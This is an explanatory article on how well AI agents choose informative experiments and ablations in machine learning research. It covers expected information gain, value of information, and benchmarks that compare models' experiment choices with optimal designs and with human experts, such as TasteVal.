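# Whether AI agents choose informative experiments and ablations in machine learning research

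## Choosing an experiment versus carrying one out

In machine learning, programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers seldom know in advance which change to a model or its data will help, so they run experiments, in which they train a model or test an existing one under conditions chosen to answer a question. Most questions allow far more experiments than researchers have the computing time to run, so they have to choose experiments as well as carry them out.

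AI agents now do much of the work of running experiments. An agent is a language model (a system trained to predict and produce text) that acts in steps, using tools such as a command line, a search engine or a queue of jobs for a graphics processor. Its scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) put the company's systems at the level of a "research intern", meaning that they carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Agents' success at assigned tasks does not show whether they could make those decisions well.

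### One turn of the research loop

Suppose a small team trains a language model on web text. Training lowers the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The team compares recipes during the work by their loss on a validation set, which is text kept out of training. It saves a separate test set for the end, because repeatedly picking the best validation score leads to choices that suit that particular text. The team's usual recipe is the baseline that a new result has to beat, and it reaches a loss of 3.20. Then someone changes the schedule for how fast the model learns at each stage and, at the same time, adds a filter that removes low-quality pages. With both changes, the loss falls to 3.12.

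Several experiments could help show whether the new schedule or the text filter lowered the loss. The team could keep the new schedule and go back to unfiltered text, or keep the filter and go back to the old schedule. Either run would be an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method to measure what that part contributes. The team could also repeat the old and new recipes with other seeds, the numbers that fix a training run's random choices, such as the order of the text. Repeats show how much the loss varies by chance. Training a model ten times larger with both changes, or adjusting the schedule further in the hope of reaching a loss of 3.10, might well yield a better model but would not show which change lowered the loss.

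Say the team picks the first ablation, with the new schedule and unfiltered text. Somebody edits the configuration, launches the run, checks that it has not crashed and reads off a loss of 3.13. The new schedule alone has lowered the loss by 0.07, and removing the filter from the full recipe raises it by only 0.01, but the filter might still do a lot by itself. If the filter with the old schedule also reached 3.13, the two changes would overlap almost completely and the team could keep whichever was cheaper. If it reached 3.19, nearly all the improvement would come from the schedule. The 0.01 difference may also be chance, since nobody has measured how much the loss varies between seeds. The team must then choose between running the other ablation and repeating a few runs with different seeds.

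The filter also shrinks the pool of text, so over the same number of training steps the model sees each remaining page more often. If the filter did turn out to matter, the cause could be repetition rather than text quality. To test this, the team needs a control, a run that differs from the tested one only in the factor under study. Here, the control drops the same amount of text at random. The team can't tell from the four loss figures that it needs this run, so it has to think of the repetition explanation first.

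### What a written plan settles

Once the team has written down "new schedule, unfiltered text, same seed, same number of training steps, report the validation loss", the person or agent running the experiment has little left to decide. Coding, launching, debugging and reading off the number all follow from the plan. Someone has to decide separately what question to ask, which experiments to consider, which one to run, what the result means and what to run next. Where choosing ends and carrying out begins depends on how detailed the plan is. If the plan omits the number of training steps, whoever implements it has to make that research decision, quite possibly without anyone noticing.

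*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark in which one model designs experiments and another codes them, includes a sample request that shows how much detail a complete plan needs. The task is to select training text in nine languages. The request gives each language an equal share of a 500-million-token budget (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads), takes whole documents in their stored order, and repeats the small Zulu and Basque collections until their shares are full. It also sets the shuffling seed to 0, leaves every training setting at its default, and lists the figures to report. Only half a line, at the start, gives the purpose of the run, which is to provide a baseline for measuring the effect of selection. Most of the judgement is in that half line, and the other instructions are detailed enough that the coder doesn't have to make any judgements.

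OpenAI uses a finer division from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The company sorted the text that coding agents produced for its researchers into these categories. The amount of text in every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning stayed a minimal fraction of the total. This is evidence of what researchers hand over to agents, but only weak evidence of what agents could do if asked. A plan also takes few words compared with the code that carries it out.

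Agents also cannot yet carry out experiments reliably. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI figures from November 2026. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and their success rate was 79% for checks on training runs and about 25% for complex code for serving models. An agent may fail at research because it chooses the wrong experiments or cannot carry them out.

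### Research taste, and the part of it that concerns experiments

Researchers call the ability to choose experiments "taste". In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, machine learning researcher Chris Olah distinguished taste, the ability to pick good problems and good ways to approach them, from technique. Technique is the equivalent of a chemist's skill with pipettes and includes training models, programming well, and handling distributed systems. Olah thought taste was probably harder to develop.

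Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as deciding which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from the results. They then hold the problem fixed and measure the rest, which they call experimental taste. The separation matters because the two parts get different feedback. Our imaginary team will know within a day or so whether its ablation settled anything. It may take years to learn whether the team should have been working on web-text filters at all, and people may never agree. Choosing informative experiments is part of experimental taste, but the choice of problem is also relevant here because several studies test both at once.

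An agent can carry out every step of a plan competently and still choose uninformative experiments. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six models to propose small, cheap experiments that would follow up a recent paper. Two other agents carried out all the proposals, so that a model's weak coding would not count against its ideas. Proposals from GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, led to sound experiments as often as those from the larger GPT-6.1 Sol, meaning that the runs were valid and matched their descriptions. But only 38% of Luna's sound experiments produced evidence for, against or mixed on their own hypothesis, compared with 74% of Sol's. The rest left the question open. Three language models, including Sol, made these judgements, though two had to agree and none knew which model had proposed which experiment. The judging alone probably doesn't explain a gap this wide.

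Tests that score only the final result of a project cannot separate an agent's skill at choosing experiments from its skill at carrying them out. An early example is RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues published in 2024 to compare language model agents with human experts. It gave the agent a research engineering task and scored the result on a fixed metric. Two agents could tie on such a task even if one wrote fast, correct code and tried forty fairly obvious changes, while the other lost half its time to bugs and succeeded with three well-chosen runs. Nobody could tell from the score which agent to trust with a question where forty tries were not feasible. A low score is just as ambiguous, because a bug can make a good idea look bad. Jaffe and Sherburn make this criticism of end-to-end benchmarks in general, and cite RE-Bench among them. The criticism does not apply to RE-Bench as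 a measure of the whole job, though with a fixed metric the agent never has to decide what to measure.

### Three ways of testing the choice

To test the choice of experiment separately from its execution, a study needs a point of comparison. Researchers have used what human authors did, expert opinion, and the results of running the experiment.

The least resource-intensive method is to hide part of a finished paper and ask the model to fill it in. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) shows a model a paper up to the end of its method section and counts how many of the paper's ablations appear in the model's plan. This scoring can count a good proposal as wrong because it isn't in the paper. Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 proposals from GPT 5.4 and found that 58 matched the papers and only 7 were valuable but not in them, so the method would have marked down about one in nine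 useful proposals. That loss is tolerable for ablations, which depend closely on the parts of the method.

It may be a much larger one where the authors had more freedom. A LessWrong post, *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, took four AI safety papers, hid everything except the main claim and let seven models propose up to 64 experiments each. Together the models recovered all eight hidden claims of one paper but only two of the seven in another. Five of those seven concerned a single technique that the authors had picked as a case study, so a model that did not think of it missed all five. Giving the models the first of the five did little to help them find the others, which suggests that the case study is not the whole explanation. The post acknowledges that a paper follows one of many possible paths. A low score may therefore reflect a poor plan or an idiosyncratic paper.

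In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts rated AI proposals alongside real papers from 2026 without knowing which was which. The AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared received the lowest ratings. This suggests that most of them were weaker directions rather than missed opportunities, but the experts were judging whole research directions, and they rated the AI proposals before anyone had tried them.

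Papers are also a flawed standard for judging an agent's choices because they leave out the wrong turns. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) extracted 13,271 decisions about methods, experiments and ablations from the saved code histories of 599 projects. The projects' researchers later abandoned 11.5% of these decisions and replaced another 12.1%. Such histories let evaluators compare a model's next step with the one the researchers took at that point, even if they later dropped it. But nearly a quarter of the human decisions did not last, and an agent would get credit for matching those too. The histories also omit decisions that left no trace in the code, such as dropping an experiment after a colleague argued against it.

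**What experts think.** Experts can judge proposals that no human has made, but they disagree with each other. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much by asking AI safety researchers to score research proposals, which mix the choice of problem with the choice of approach. It estimated that two researchers would agree on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers had talked in pairs and only their confident judgements were kept. It reached 77% on the 92 pairs of proposals that make up the benchmark, which were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Claude Fable 5, the best model in August 2026, agreed with the experts on 60% of these pairs.

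So the experts did share some judgment, and the model shared less of it. But the filtering that made the labels usable also removed the close calls, and choosing between two plausible ablations is usually a close call. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

Experts may also agree on a proposal and be wrong. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model, and reviewers scored the finished work. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. This erased the lead the model's ideas had held as proposals, so judging the proposals alone would have given the wrong result.

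Real results avoid that mistake, and researchers can get them by looking them up or by running the proposals. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) took the first approach, collecting 1,585 pairs of ideas from published papers and testing whether models could predict which idea in each pair had performed better. A version of GPT-4.1 trained for this task and given a paper-search tool was right 77% of the time on the full set, and it beat a group of 25 human experts on language-processing ideas. Standard models of the time, such as o3, did no better than guessing. Kanke took the second approach and ran all 415 proposals in rTaste, including those the agents had ranked last. This takes much more computing, so the experiments have to be small, and each of Kanke's had at most 45 minutes on a single GPU.

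Even a real result can be a poor guide to whether the experiment was well chosen. The code may be wrong, or the difference may be noise. A result can also disappoint the person who proposed the experiment and still be informative. In Kanke's study, each agent had to name in advance a threshold that its result would pass. Four of the proposals for one paper tested the same idea, that a model's own prediction errors do more damage than random errors of equal size, and all three reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three agents had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. Counting successes would rank the fourth experiment below the others, although it gave the researcher the same information. An experiment's value depends on how much it can be expected to reduce uncertainty about the competing explanations, which has to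 be judged across all the results it could have given, including the one it did.

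## What makes an experiment informative

Dennis Lindley's 1956 paper *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* introduced a way to calculate how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty. Lindley took the idea from Claude Shannon's theory of communication over noisy lines. He treated the fact a researcher wants to know as the message sent, and the data as the garbled version received. In Bayesian experimental design, which grew out of this work, researchers look for the experiment whose data will, on average, reduce uncertainty about that fact the most.

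### Entropy and expected information gain

Suppose a researcher has listed the possible explanations of a finding and given each a probability, p(θ), where θ stands for an explanation. Entropy measures how uncertain the researcher is overall:

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

The sum is over the explanations, and the result is in bits. Two equally likely explanations have an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The entropy is zero when the researcher is certain which explanation is correct.

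An experiment gives a result, y, and the researcher revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the explanations that made the result more likely. The information gain is the entropy before the result minus the entropy after it. The expected information gain, or EIG, is the average of this figure over all the results the experiment could give, each weighted by its probability:

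EIG = H(θ) − Σ p(y) H(θ | y)

Here H(θ | y) is the entropy that remains after result y. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, point out that the EIG is also the mutual information between explanation and result, meaning the amount that knowing either one would reveal about the other. This allows the same number to be worked out from the other side:

EIG = H(y) − Σ p(θ) H(y | θ)

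An experiment's informativeness is how unsure the researcher is about its result, minus how unsure the researcher would still be after learning which explanation is right. An informative experiment therefore has a result that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew the right explanation.

### Two explanations of one gain

Say a team changes a model's loss function and also trains the model for longer, and its accuracy on a benchmark rises. Assume for now that exactly one of the two changes caused the gain, and that the team gives each a probability of 0.5, so it starts with 1 bit of uncertainty.

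One option is to train a larger model with both changes. The team expects the gain to appear again with probability 0.9, whichever change caused it. Either result would therefore leave the probability of each explanation at 0.5, so the expected information gain (EIG) is 0 bits.

Alternatively, the team can remove the new loss and keep the longer schedule. The gain survives with probability 0.1 if the loss caused it, and with probability 0.9 if the schedule did. If the gain survives, Bayes' rule gives the schedule a probability of (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. If it vanishes, the loss gets 0.9 by the same arithmetic. Either way, the entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.47, so the expected information gain (EIG) is about 0.53 bits.

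The larger run is useless for this question, but if the team wanted to know whether the recipe works at the larger size, and one run would settle that, the same run would have an EIG of 0.47 bits. Rainforth and colleagues note that researchers can define an EIG for almost any quantity, including the best setting of a parameter or a future prediction. Researchers therefore have to specify what they want to learn before they can judge whether an experiment is informative.

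The second formula also shows why running an experiment with a known result is pointless. The EIG cannot be larger than H(y), which is zero if the team can already predict the result exactly. However, a surprising result can also be uninformative. The team gave the larger run only a 0.1 probability of failing, so a failure would be surprising (3.3 bits, by Shannon's measure), but the team still wouldn't know which change caused the original gain. Similarly, a training run that crashes half the time for unrelated reasons is as unpredictable as a coin toss and has an EIG of zero.

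Conversely, a useful result can leave the team less certain than before. If the team had started out 90% sure that the loss was responsible and the gain then survived without it, each explanation would have a probability of 0.5 and the entropy would have risen. The information gain from a single result can therefore be negative, although the EIG never is.

### What the information costs and what it is worth

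The example so far has ignored how much compute each experiment uses. Suppose the larger run takes 2,000 GPU hours and removing the loss takes 200. The team could also remove the loss on a small model, which would take 20 GPU hours. This would be a pilot experiment, a small run used to decide whether a larger one is worth doing. Small models are a less reliable guide, so suppose the gain survives in the pilot with probability 0.3 if the loss caused it and 0.7 if the schedule did.

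| Experiment | Chance of seeing the gain (loss caused it / schedule caused it) | EIG in bits | GPU hours | Bits per 100 GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, both changes | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Full-size model, new loss removed | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.53 | 200 | 0.27 |
| Small model, new loss removed | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.12 | 20 | 0.59 |

The pilot ranks first in bits per GPU hour, but this ratio is only good for comparing next steps. Ten pilots would use the same 200 GPU hours as the full-size run, and multiplying one pilot's information by ten gives 1.19 bits, more than the 1 bit there is to learn. If the pilots' errors were independent, the ten together would provide about 0.68 bits, which is still more than the full-size run would. But the errors may well not be independent. If small models respond to the new loss differently from large ones, all ten pilots will mislead the team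 in the same way.

Bits also leave out what the team will do with the answer. The value of information is the expected payoff of the best decision after seeing the result, minus the expected payoff of the best decision without it:

VoI = Σ p(y) max U(a | y) − max U(a)

U(a) is the expected payoff of action a, and each maximum is over the available actions. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, describes the EIG as the special case of this in which the payoff is the reduction in uncertainty.

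Suppose the team now has to decide whether to keep the new loss, which slows training, in a big final run. Dropping it would save 3,000 GPU hours if the schedule caused the gain, but would set the team back the equivalent of 10,000 if the loss did. At even odds, the team should keep it. If the gain survived the full-size ablation, dropping the loss would save an expected 0.9 × 3,000 − 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,700 GPU hours. That result has a 50% chance, so the ablation is worth 850 GPU hours and takes 200. For a final run a tenth of the size, it would be worth only 85, so the team should skip it.

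A single pilot came first in bits per GPU hour, but it can't change the team's decision. Even if the gain survived, the schedule's probability would rise only to 0.7, and the team would still keep the loss. Two pilots that both showed the gain would raise it to 0.84, which is enough to change the decision, but a team that looked only one experiment ahead would never run the first. Rainforth and colleagues describe the same weakness in the usual way of planning a series of experiments, which is to pick whichever has the highest EIG now, without considering how that choice affects what later experiments can reveal. They report that newer methods, which train a neural network in simulation to plan for the total information from the series, choose better designs.

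### Seeking information and seeking a higher score

Many agents work by hill-climbing, which means repeatedly making changes and keeping those that raise a known score. A hill-climbing agent in our example would keep both changes because accuracy went up, then try a third.

Keeping changes that improve the score, without finding out why they help, is often the right policy. When the task is to make a program faster without changing its output, a test can check the output, and the running time is the score. Each trial takes little compute, speed is what people want, and it hardly matters why a change helped. Finding the cause would take runs that could be used to look for further improvements.

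The policy works less well when someone has to use the result elsewhere. A team that moves its recipe to a much larger model needs to know which changes to carry over, and a final score after many accepted changes doesn't show that. Making one change at a time helps, since each step then compares the recipe with and without that change. But the agent still learns only that the change helped when added to that particular recipe. The new loss might help only because it has the same effect as a higher learning rate, and an agent that is just trying to raise the score has no reason to check.

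*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) splits expected information gain (EIG) into two parts: information about which family of models is right, and information about the parameters within each family. Tuning can yield mostly the second kind. Suppose a team changes both the training schedule and the loss, and sees a gain. The team would learn a lot about the best schedule length from ten runs with different lengths, but might learn little about whether the schedule or the loss produced the gain.

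Exploration versus exploitation is the choice between learning more and using what one already knows. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice with a version of the board game Battleship. On each turn, a player either asks a yes/no question about where the ships are or fires at a square, with at most 15 questions and 40 shots per game. Under the researchers' rule, the player estimates the chance of a hit with the best shot now and with the best shot after hearing the answer to the best question. The player asks if the later chance, multiplied by 0.95 to allow for the delay, is higher than the current one, and otherwise fires. If the later chance is 50%, which the multiplier reduces to 47.5%, the player should ask when the current chance is 40% but fire when it is 48%.

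In a game where players ask questions and take shots to find ships, the 42 human participants and GPT-5 asked about eight questions per game, several of them early and some later. Two weaker models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, asked more than 14, and Llama 4 Scout tended to ask all of its questions at the start. When the researchers' software chose more informative questions for these two models, their targeting scores rose by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they could not turn the information into good moves. When the software also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76.

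### Where the formula stops helping

In Battleship, a computer can work out the probability of a "yes" by listing boards that fit the evidence and counting how many would give that answer, but a machine learning team has to guess the probabilities of its experimental results. Rainforth and colleagues accept that choosing experiments from such probabilities works only as well as the underlying model of the experiment, and say that rules of thumb can work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

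Bad starting probabilities are especially harmful because they affect which experiments look worth running. If our team had been 99% sure that the loss was responsible, it would have calculated an EIG of only 0.025 bits for the full-size ablation, and would probably have skipped the one run that could have corrected its view. Language models may have a similar problem. In *BoxingGym*, Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) had models run experiments in ten simulated settings, such as animal populations and people's choices between money now and money later. After ten experiments, the models often predicted new results better when the prompt left out what the numbers meant. In some cases, models that knew what the numbers meant made a strong assumption at the start and never revised it.

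The right explanation may also be missing from the list. For example, neither change may have had any effect, and the first run may have been lucky. The team might give luck a probability of 0.2 and the other two explanations 0.4 each, and assume that a lucky gain would show up again with probability 0.1. If the gain then vanishes when the team removes the loss, the probability that the loss was responsible is 0.62, whereas a team that hadn't considered luck would put it at 0.9.

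Murphy's system deals with part of this problem. It checks how well its best model predicts the data and, if the errors are too large, has a language model propose new candidates. In one simulated chemistry problem this happened twice, and the error fell sharply after the second round. But the check only works when every listed explanation fits badly. In the lucky-run case, the explanation that the loss was responsible fits the data well, so the check would not trigger a search for others.

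Sometimes a result changes the question. Someone checking the ablation might find benchmark questions in the training text. The team would then ask whether the benchmark measured anything, rather than which change raised the accuracy. An estimate of the experiment's value based only on the two original explanations could not have accounted for that discovery.

### How close language models come to the optimum

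To compare a model's choice of experiment with the best possible one, an evaluator needs to know the probability of each result under each hypothesis. Researchers have therefore tested models in games, simulated sciences and existing biological datasets rather than on live machine learning projects.

Gandhi and colleagues compared the expected information gain (EIG) of each chosen experiment with that of the best of 100 random designs, and called the shortfall "regret". GPT-4o had the lowest regret of six models from 2024 and early 2025. One version of Qwen2.5 predicted well in some settings but had higher regret, so good predictions did not guarantee good designs. The best of 100 random designs is a lenient standard, since a better design may exist outside that sample.

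In Grand and colleagues' Battleship experiments, a question could yield at most 0.53 bits because they assumed that one answer in ten would be wrong. Our ablation has the same limit for the same reason. Llama 4 Scout could have worked out the answers to 18.5% of its questions from the game so far, and GPT-4o 14.6%. Humans and GPT-5 rarely asked such questions. When the researchers had each model suggest up to ten questions and used the one with the highest calculated EIG, these shares fell to 0.2% and 1.2%, and the best average EIG was 94% of the limit. The models could evidently think of good questions but often didn't pick them.

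Explicitly calculating expected information gain (EIG) also helps more recent models choose experiments. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave each model a biological hypothesis and 16 relevant experiments with hidden results, and let it choose which results to reveal. A random first choice gained 0.023 bits on average. The best directly prompted model, among a group including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gained 0.062. A method that estimated the EIG of all 16 experiments, using a small model trained to give accurate probabilities, gained 0.155. When simply asked to pick an experiment, that trained model did no better than the others.

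The method's lead over prompted models may be smaller than it looks. Igoe and colleagues measured information gain with a version of the same trained model that the method is built on, which could favour the method. The best prompted models matched it in one of the three areas of biology, and it was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 when judged by the probability given to the correct answer. The test also treated all experiments as equally expensive, so it does not cover the trade-off between information and cost.

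*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models' whole series of choices with those of an ideal Bayesian agent. Models had to identify an invented protein class out of eight by choosing among six kinds of measurement. Without step-by-step reasoning, their final probability for the right answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than the ideal agent's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent in the simpler version of the task. In a version too complex for exact calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it only when it could run code. The comparison measures choosing experiments and updating beliefs together, so it doesn't show how much of the gap without reasoning came from poor choices of experiment.

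*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, November 2026) tested how well ten models chose experiments on 200 simulated chemical reactions. Each reaction followed one of 20 known mechanisms, and the model had five experiments to identify which one. It set the starting concentrations for each experiment, then saw how well every mechanism fitted the data so far. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 identified more mechanisms than a simple design that spread five experiments evenly over the possible conditions. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 roughly equalled it, and the other five models did worse. Choosing experiments by approximate expected information gain (EIG) beat every model, but this method could simulate each mechanism before choosing and the models could not.

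One comparison method tried to reduce uncertainty by learning which concentrations had coincided with low entropy in past rounds. It used no knowledge of the mechanisms, and it did worse than spreading the experiments evenly. This suggests that optimizing a measure of information is no substitute for working out what each hypothesis predicts.

Kuroki and colleagues also had language models grade the agents' written reasoning. Nearly all the agents could tell which mechanisms were still plausible, but the weaker ones had more trouble using that to design an experiment. In one case, two agents had narrowed the possibilities to the same few mechanisms. One proposed limiting the starting material, which would stall the reaction under one mechanism but not under two of the others. The other proposed adding some of the product, which had little to do with the difference it was trying to test. Across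 the ten models, grades for experiment design correlated strongly with accuracy (rank correlation 0.92), but only one of the two chemists who checked the grades strongly agreed with them.

When nine of the models were told to follow the reasoning steps explicitly, all nine average grades for prediction rose, but the number of mechanisms each model identified did not clearly change. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained language models to imitate a Bayesian agent that always picks the question with the highest EIG, but the models did not show comparable skill on tasks left out of the training. Practice on puzzles with known probabilities may therefore do little to improve an agent's choices in machine learning research, where it has to supply the hypotheses and probabilities itself.

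## Experiment choice measured against human experts

An evaluator can calculate the best choice in Battleship or a simulated chemical reaction and compare a model's choice with it. Nobody can calculate the best choice in a real machine learning project, so Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, compared models with human experts instead. Their benchmark, TasteVal (October 2026), gives both the same research problems, the same hardware and the same programmer, and measures how much computing time each needs to reach a given result. By their estimate, the best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts.

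### Separating the researcher from the programmer

The tested model describes an experiment in prose and sends the description to a coding agent, which writes the code, runs it and returns a report. Human experts and tested models all use the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, which is not told whether a person or a model wrote the request. Because the tested model never writes or runs experiment code itself, its programming skill does not affect its results.

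This only works if the coding agent makes no research decisions. Its instructions forbid it to fill significant gaps in a request, run extra variants, explain a result or suggest a next step. If something important is missing, it must mark the experiment as failed and say what it needed to know. Two more language models monitor the requests and reports. One rejects any request that is too vague to carry out without making research decisions, or that dictates the code. On 30 requests from trial runs, its decisions all matched the benchmark authors' decisions. The other sends back any report that contains advice, interpretation or test scores.

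Each run has one Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU for up to 40 hours of use within 120 hours of clock time. Only time when the GPU is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so time the model spends thinking counts only towards the 120. The model can run one experiment at a time, watch the training curves as they come in, and cancel an experiment that looks hopeless. It can also request other work, such as statistics about the data, and it has to use the whole budget.

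The model receives a validation score after each attempt. Its final score is measured on a hidden test set, using the submission it marks as official or, if it marks none, the one with the best validation score.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks from scratch and keep them private, so that models cannot have learned the solutions. The tasks use text and images, and include choosing training data, pre-training language models, fine-tuning them, modelling human preferences, and making models resist hostile prompts. The best achievable score on each task should be far better than an expert's, which leaves room to measure better models later.

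### An example with nine languages

One further task, which they wrote but did not use, is public. It provides about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, ranging from 1.47 billion in Chinese to 12 million in Zulu. The text includes menus, cookie notices, spam and machine translations. The researcher selects 500 million tokens, and a fixed script trains a small language model on them. The score is the model's average loss on clean, high-quality text, with each language counting equally.

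The researcher may drop, repeat, or reorder documents, cut words and lines from them, and use any public model to rate their quality. The researcher may also adjust some training settings, such as the learning rate, but may not translate documents or generate new text.

The sample request for this task is an unfiltered baseline that gives each language about 55.5 million tokens. That is less than 4% of the available Chinese text, but more than four passes through the Zulu text and about one and a half through the Basque. The run would report the loss in each language and the number of repeats, which makes it more useful than if it reported only an average score.

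Suppose the Zulu loss turned out far higher than the rest. The researcher could test whether repeated text was doing harm by giving Zulu a smaller share. The poor quality of the Zulu pages could also be to blame, but filtering them would leave even less text to repeat. Chinese has so much text that a strict filter would do almost no harm. The researcher has to decide which of these to try first, with 40 GPU hours for everything, and TasteVal tests how well they choose.

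The returned report contains the nine validation losses, their mean, the training curve and the settings, with no commentary. The researcher never sees the code.

### The experts

The 24 experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Microsoft Research and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review, knowing only the outline of the problem. They then worked through the same coding agent as the models, with the same budgets, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

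At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt on each became the human baseline. A model's figure is an average over six runs per task, so in that respect the comparison favours the humans.

### Compute multiplier and performance multiplier

The compute multiplier is the compute the expert needs to reach a score, divided by the compute the model needs to reach the same score. In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, the expert uses all 40 GPU hours and the model passes the expert's final score after 20, so the multiplier is 40/20 = 2x.

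Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison always uses the lower final score. If a model finished below the expert after 40 GPU hours, and the expert had passed the model's final score after 10, the model's multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25x. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, averaged 0.07x, meaning the experts would have needed under three GPU hours to match what it achieved in 40.

Each run uses a single GPU and does one experiment at a time, so a 2x multiplier means finishing in half the time on the same hardware. It does not mean that half the hardware would be enough, because a longer run gives the researcher more chances to use one result to choose the next experiment, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments per round.

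The performance multiplier ignores how much compute a run used and compares final scores:

s = (y − y_naive) / (y_expert − y_naive)

A model's normalized score is (y − y_naive) / (y_expert − y_naive), where y is the model's test score, y_expert is the best expert's, and y_naive is the score of a deliberately weak solution that any serious attempt should beat. This gives the weak solution 0 and the expert 1. If the weak solution had a loss of 4.00 and the expert 3.60, a model that reached 3.56 would get (3.56 − 4.00) / (3.60 − 4.00) = 1.1.

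The compute multiplier does not capture some differences among the weakest and strongest runs. All runs that finish below the expert's first submission get the same multiplier, however bad they are. A run that beats the expert's best score gets credit for how early it did so, but not for any later improvement. Two models that passed the expert's best score at 20 hours would each get 2x, even if one finished barely ahead and the other far ahead.

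To reduce this problem, Jaffe and Sherburn use three references: OpenAI's GPT-4 for the oldest models, the experts for the middle group, and Claude Opus 5.0 for the newest. They compare Opus 5.5 with Opus 5.0, then multiply the result by Opus 5.0's estimated advantage over the experts to get a comparison with humans. For example, if Opus 5.0 had a 1.3x advantage over the experts, a model that needed half as much compute as Opus 5.0 would get 2.6x.

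The conversion assumes that the ratio between two references is the same at every score level. Jaffe and Sherburn found that this ratio varied up to ninefold between tasks, so they estimate it separately for each task. Even so, the 2.3x for Opus 5.5 depends partly on this conversion and is a less direct measure than timing the model against a person.

### Results

They tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, nearly all at their highest reasoning setting. The table shows a selection. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how far each figure might move with a different sample of tasks and runs.

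| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) | 23.6 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) | 23.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) | 25.3 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) | 22.4 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) | 23.1 |
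| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) | 27.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) | 37.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) | 44.0 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) | 22.5 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) | 84.8 |

Four models have estimates above 1, but only the interval for Opus 5.5 excludes a tie with the experts. Opus 5.5 also improved on the weak solution by 14% more than the best expert did. This is a smaller advantage than one might expect from the compute figure.

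An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, of which about $100 was GPU time. An expert's run cost $9,123, mostly salary at $119 an hour. Even a model that tied with the experts would therefore be far cheaper, and Jaffe and Sherburn think agents could do significantly better with the experts' budget.

The experts also proposed about twice as many experiments as the leading models, usually with a single change in each, and cancelled about five per run. Fable 5.1 tended to pack several training runs into one experiment, which gave it fewer chances to drop an idea halfway through. It cancelled fewer than one experiment per run, and a bug was typically the reason. It also rarely repeated a run with another seed, whereas the strongest experts measured the random variation at the start. All 24 experts used a helper model that answers questions about the coding agent's progress, and they asked it a median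 of 28 questions each. Models used it in 69% of runs and asked a median of four questions in those runs.

Newer models make better use of the later GPU hours. After the thirtieth hour, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved the test score of their chosen submission, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often found one working solution and spent the remaining budget adjusting its settings.

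### Why one trend speeds up and the other does not

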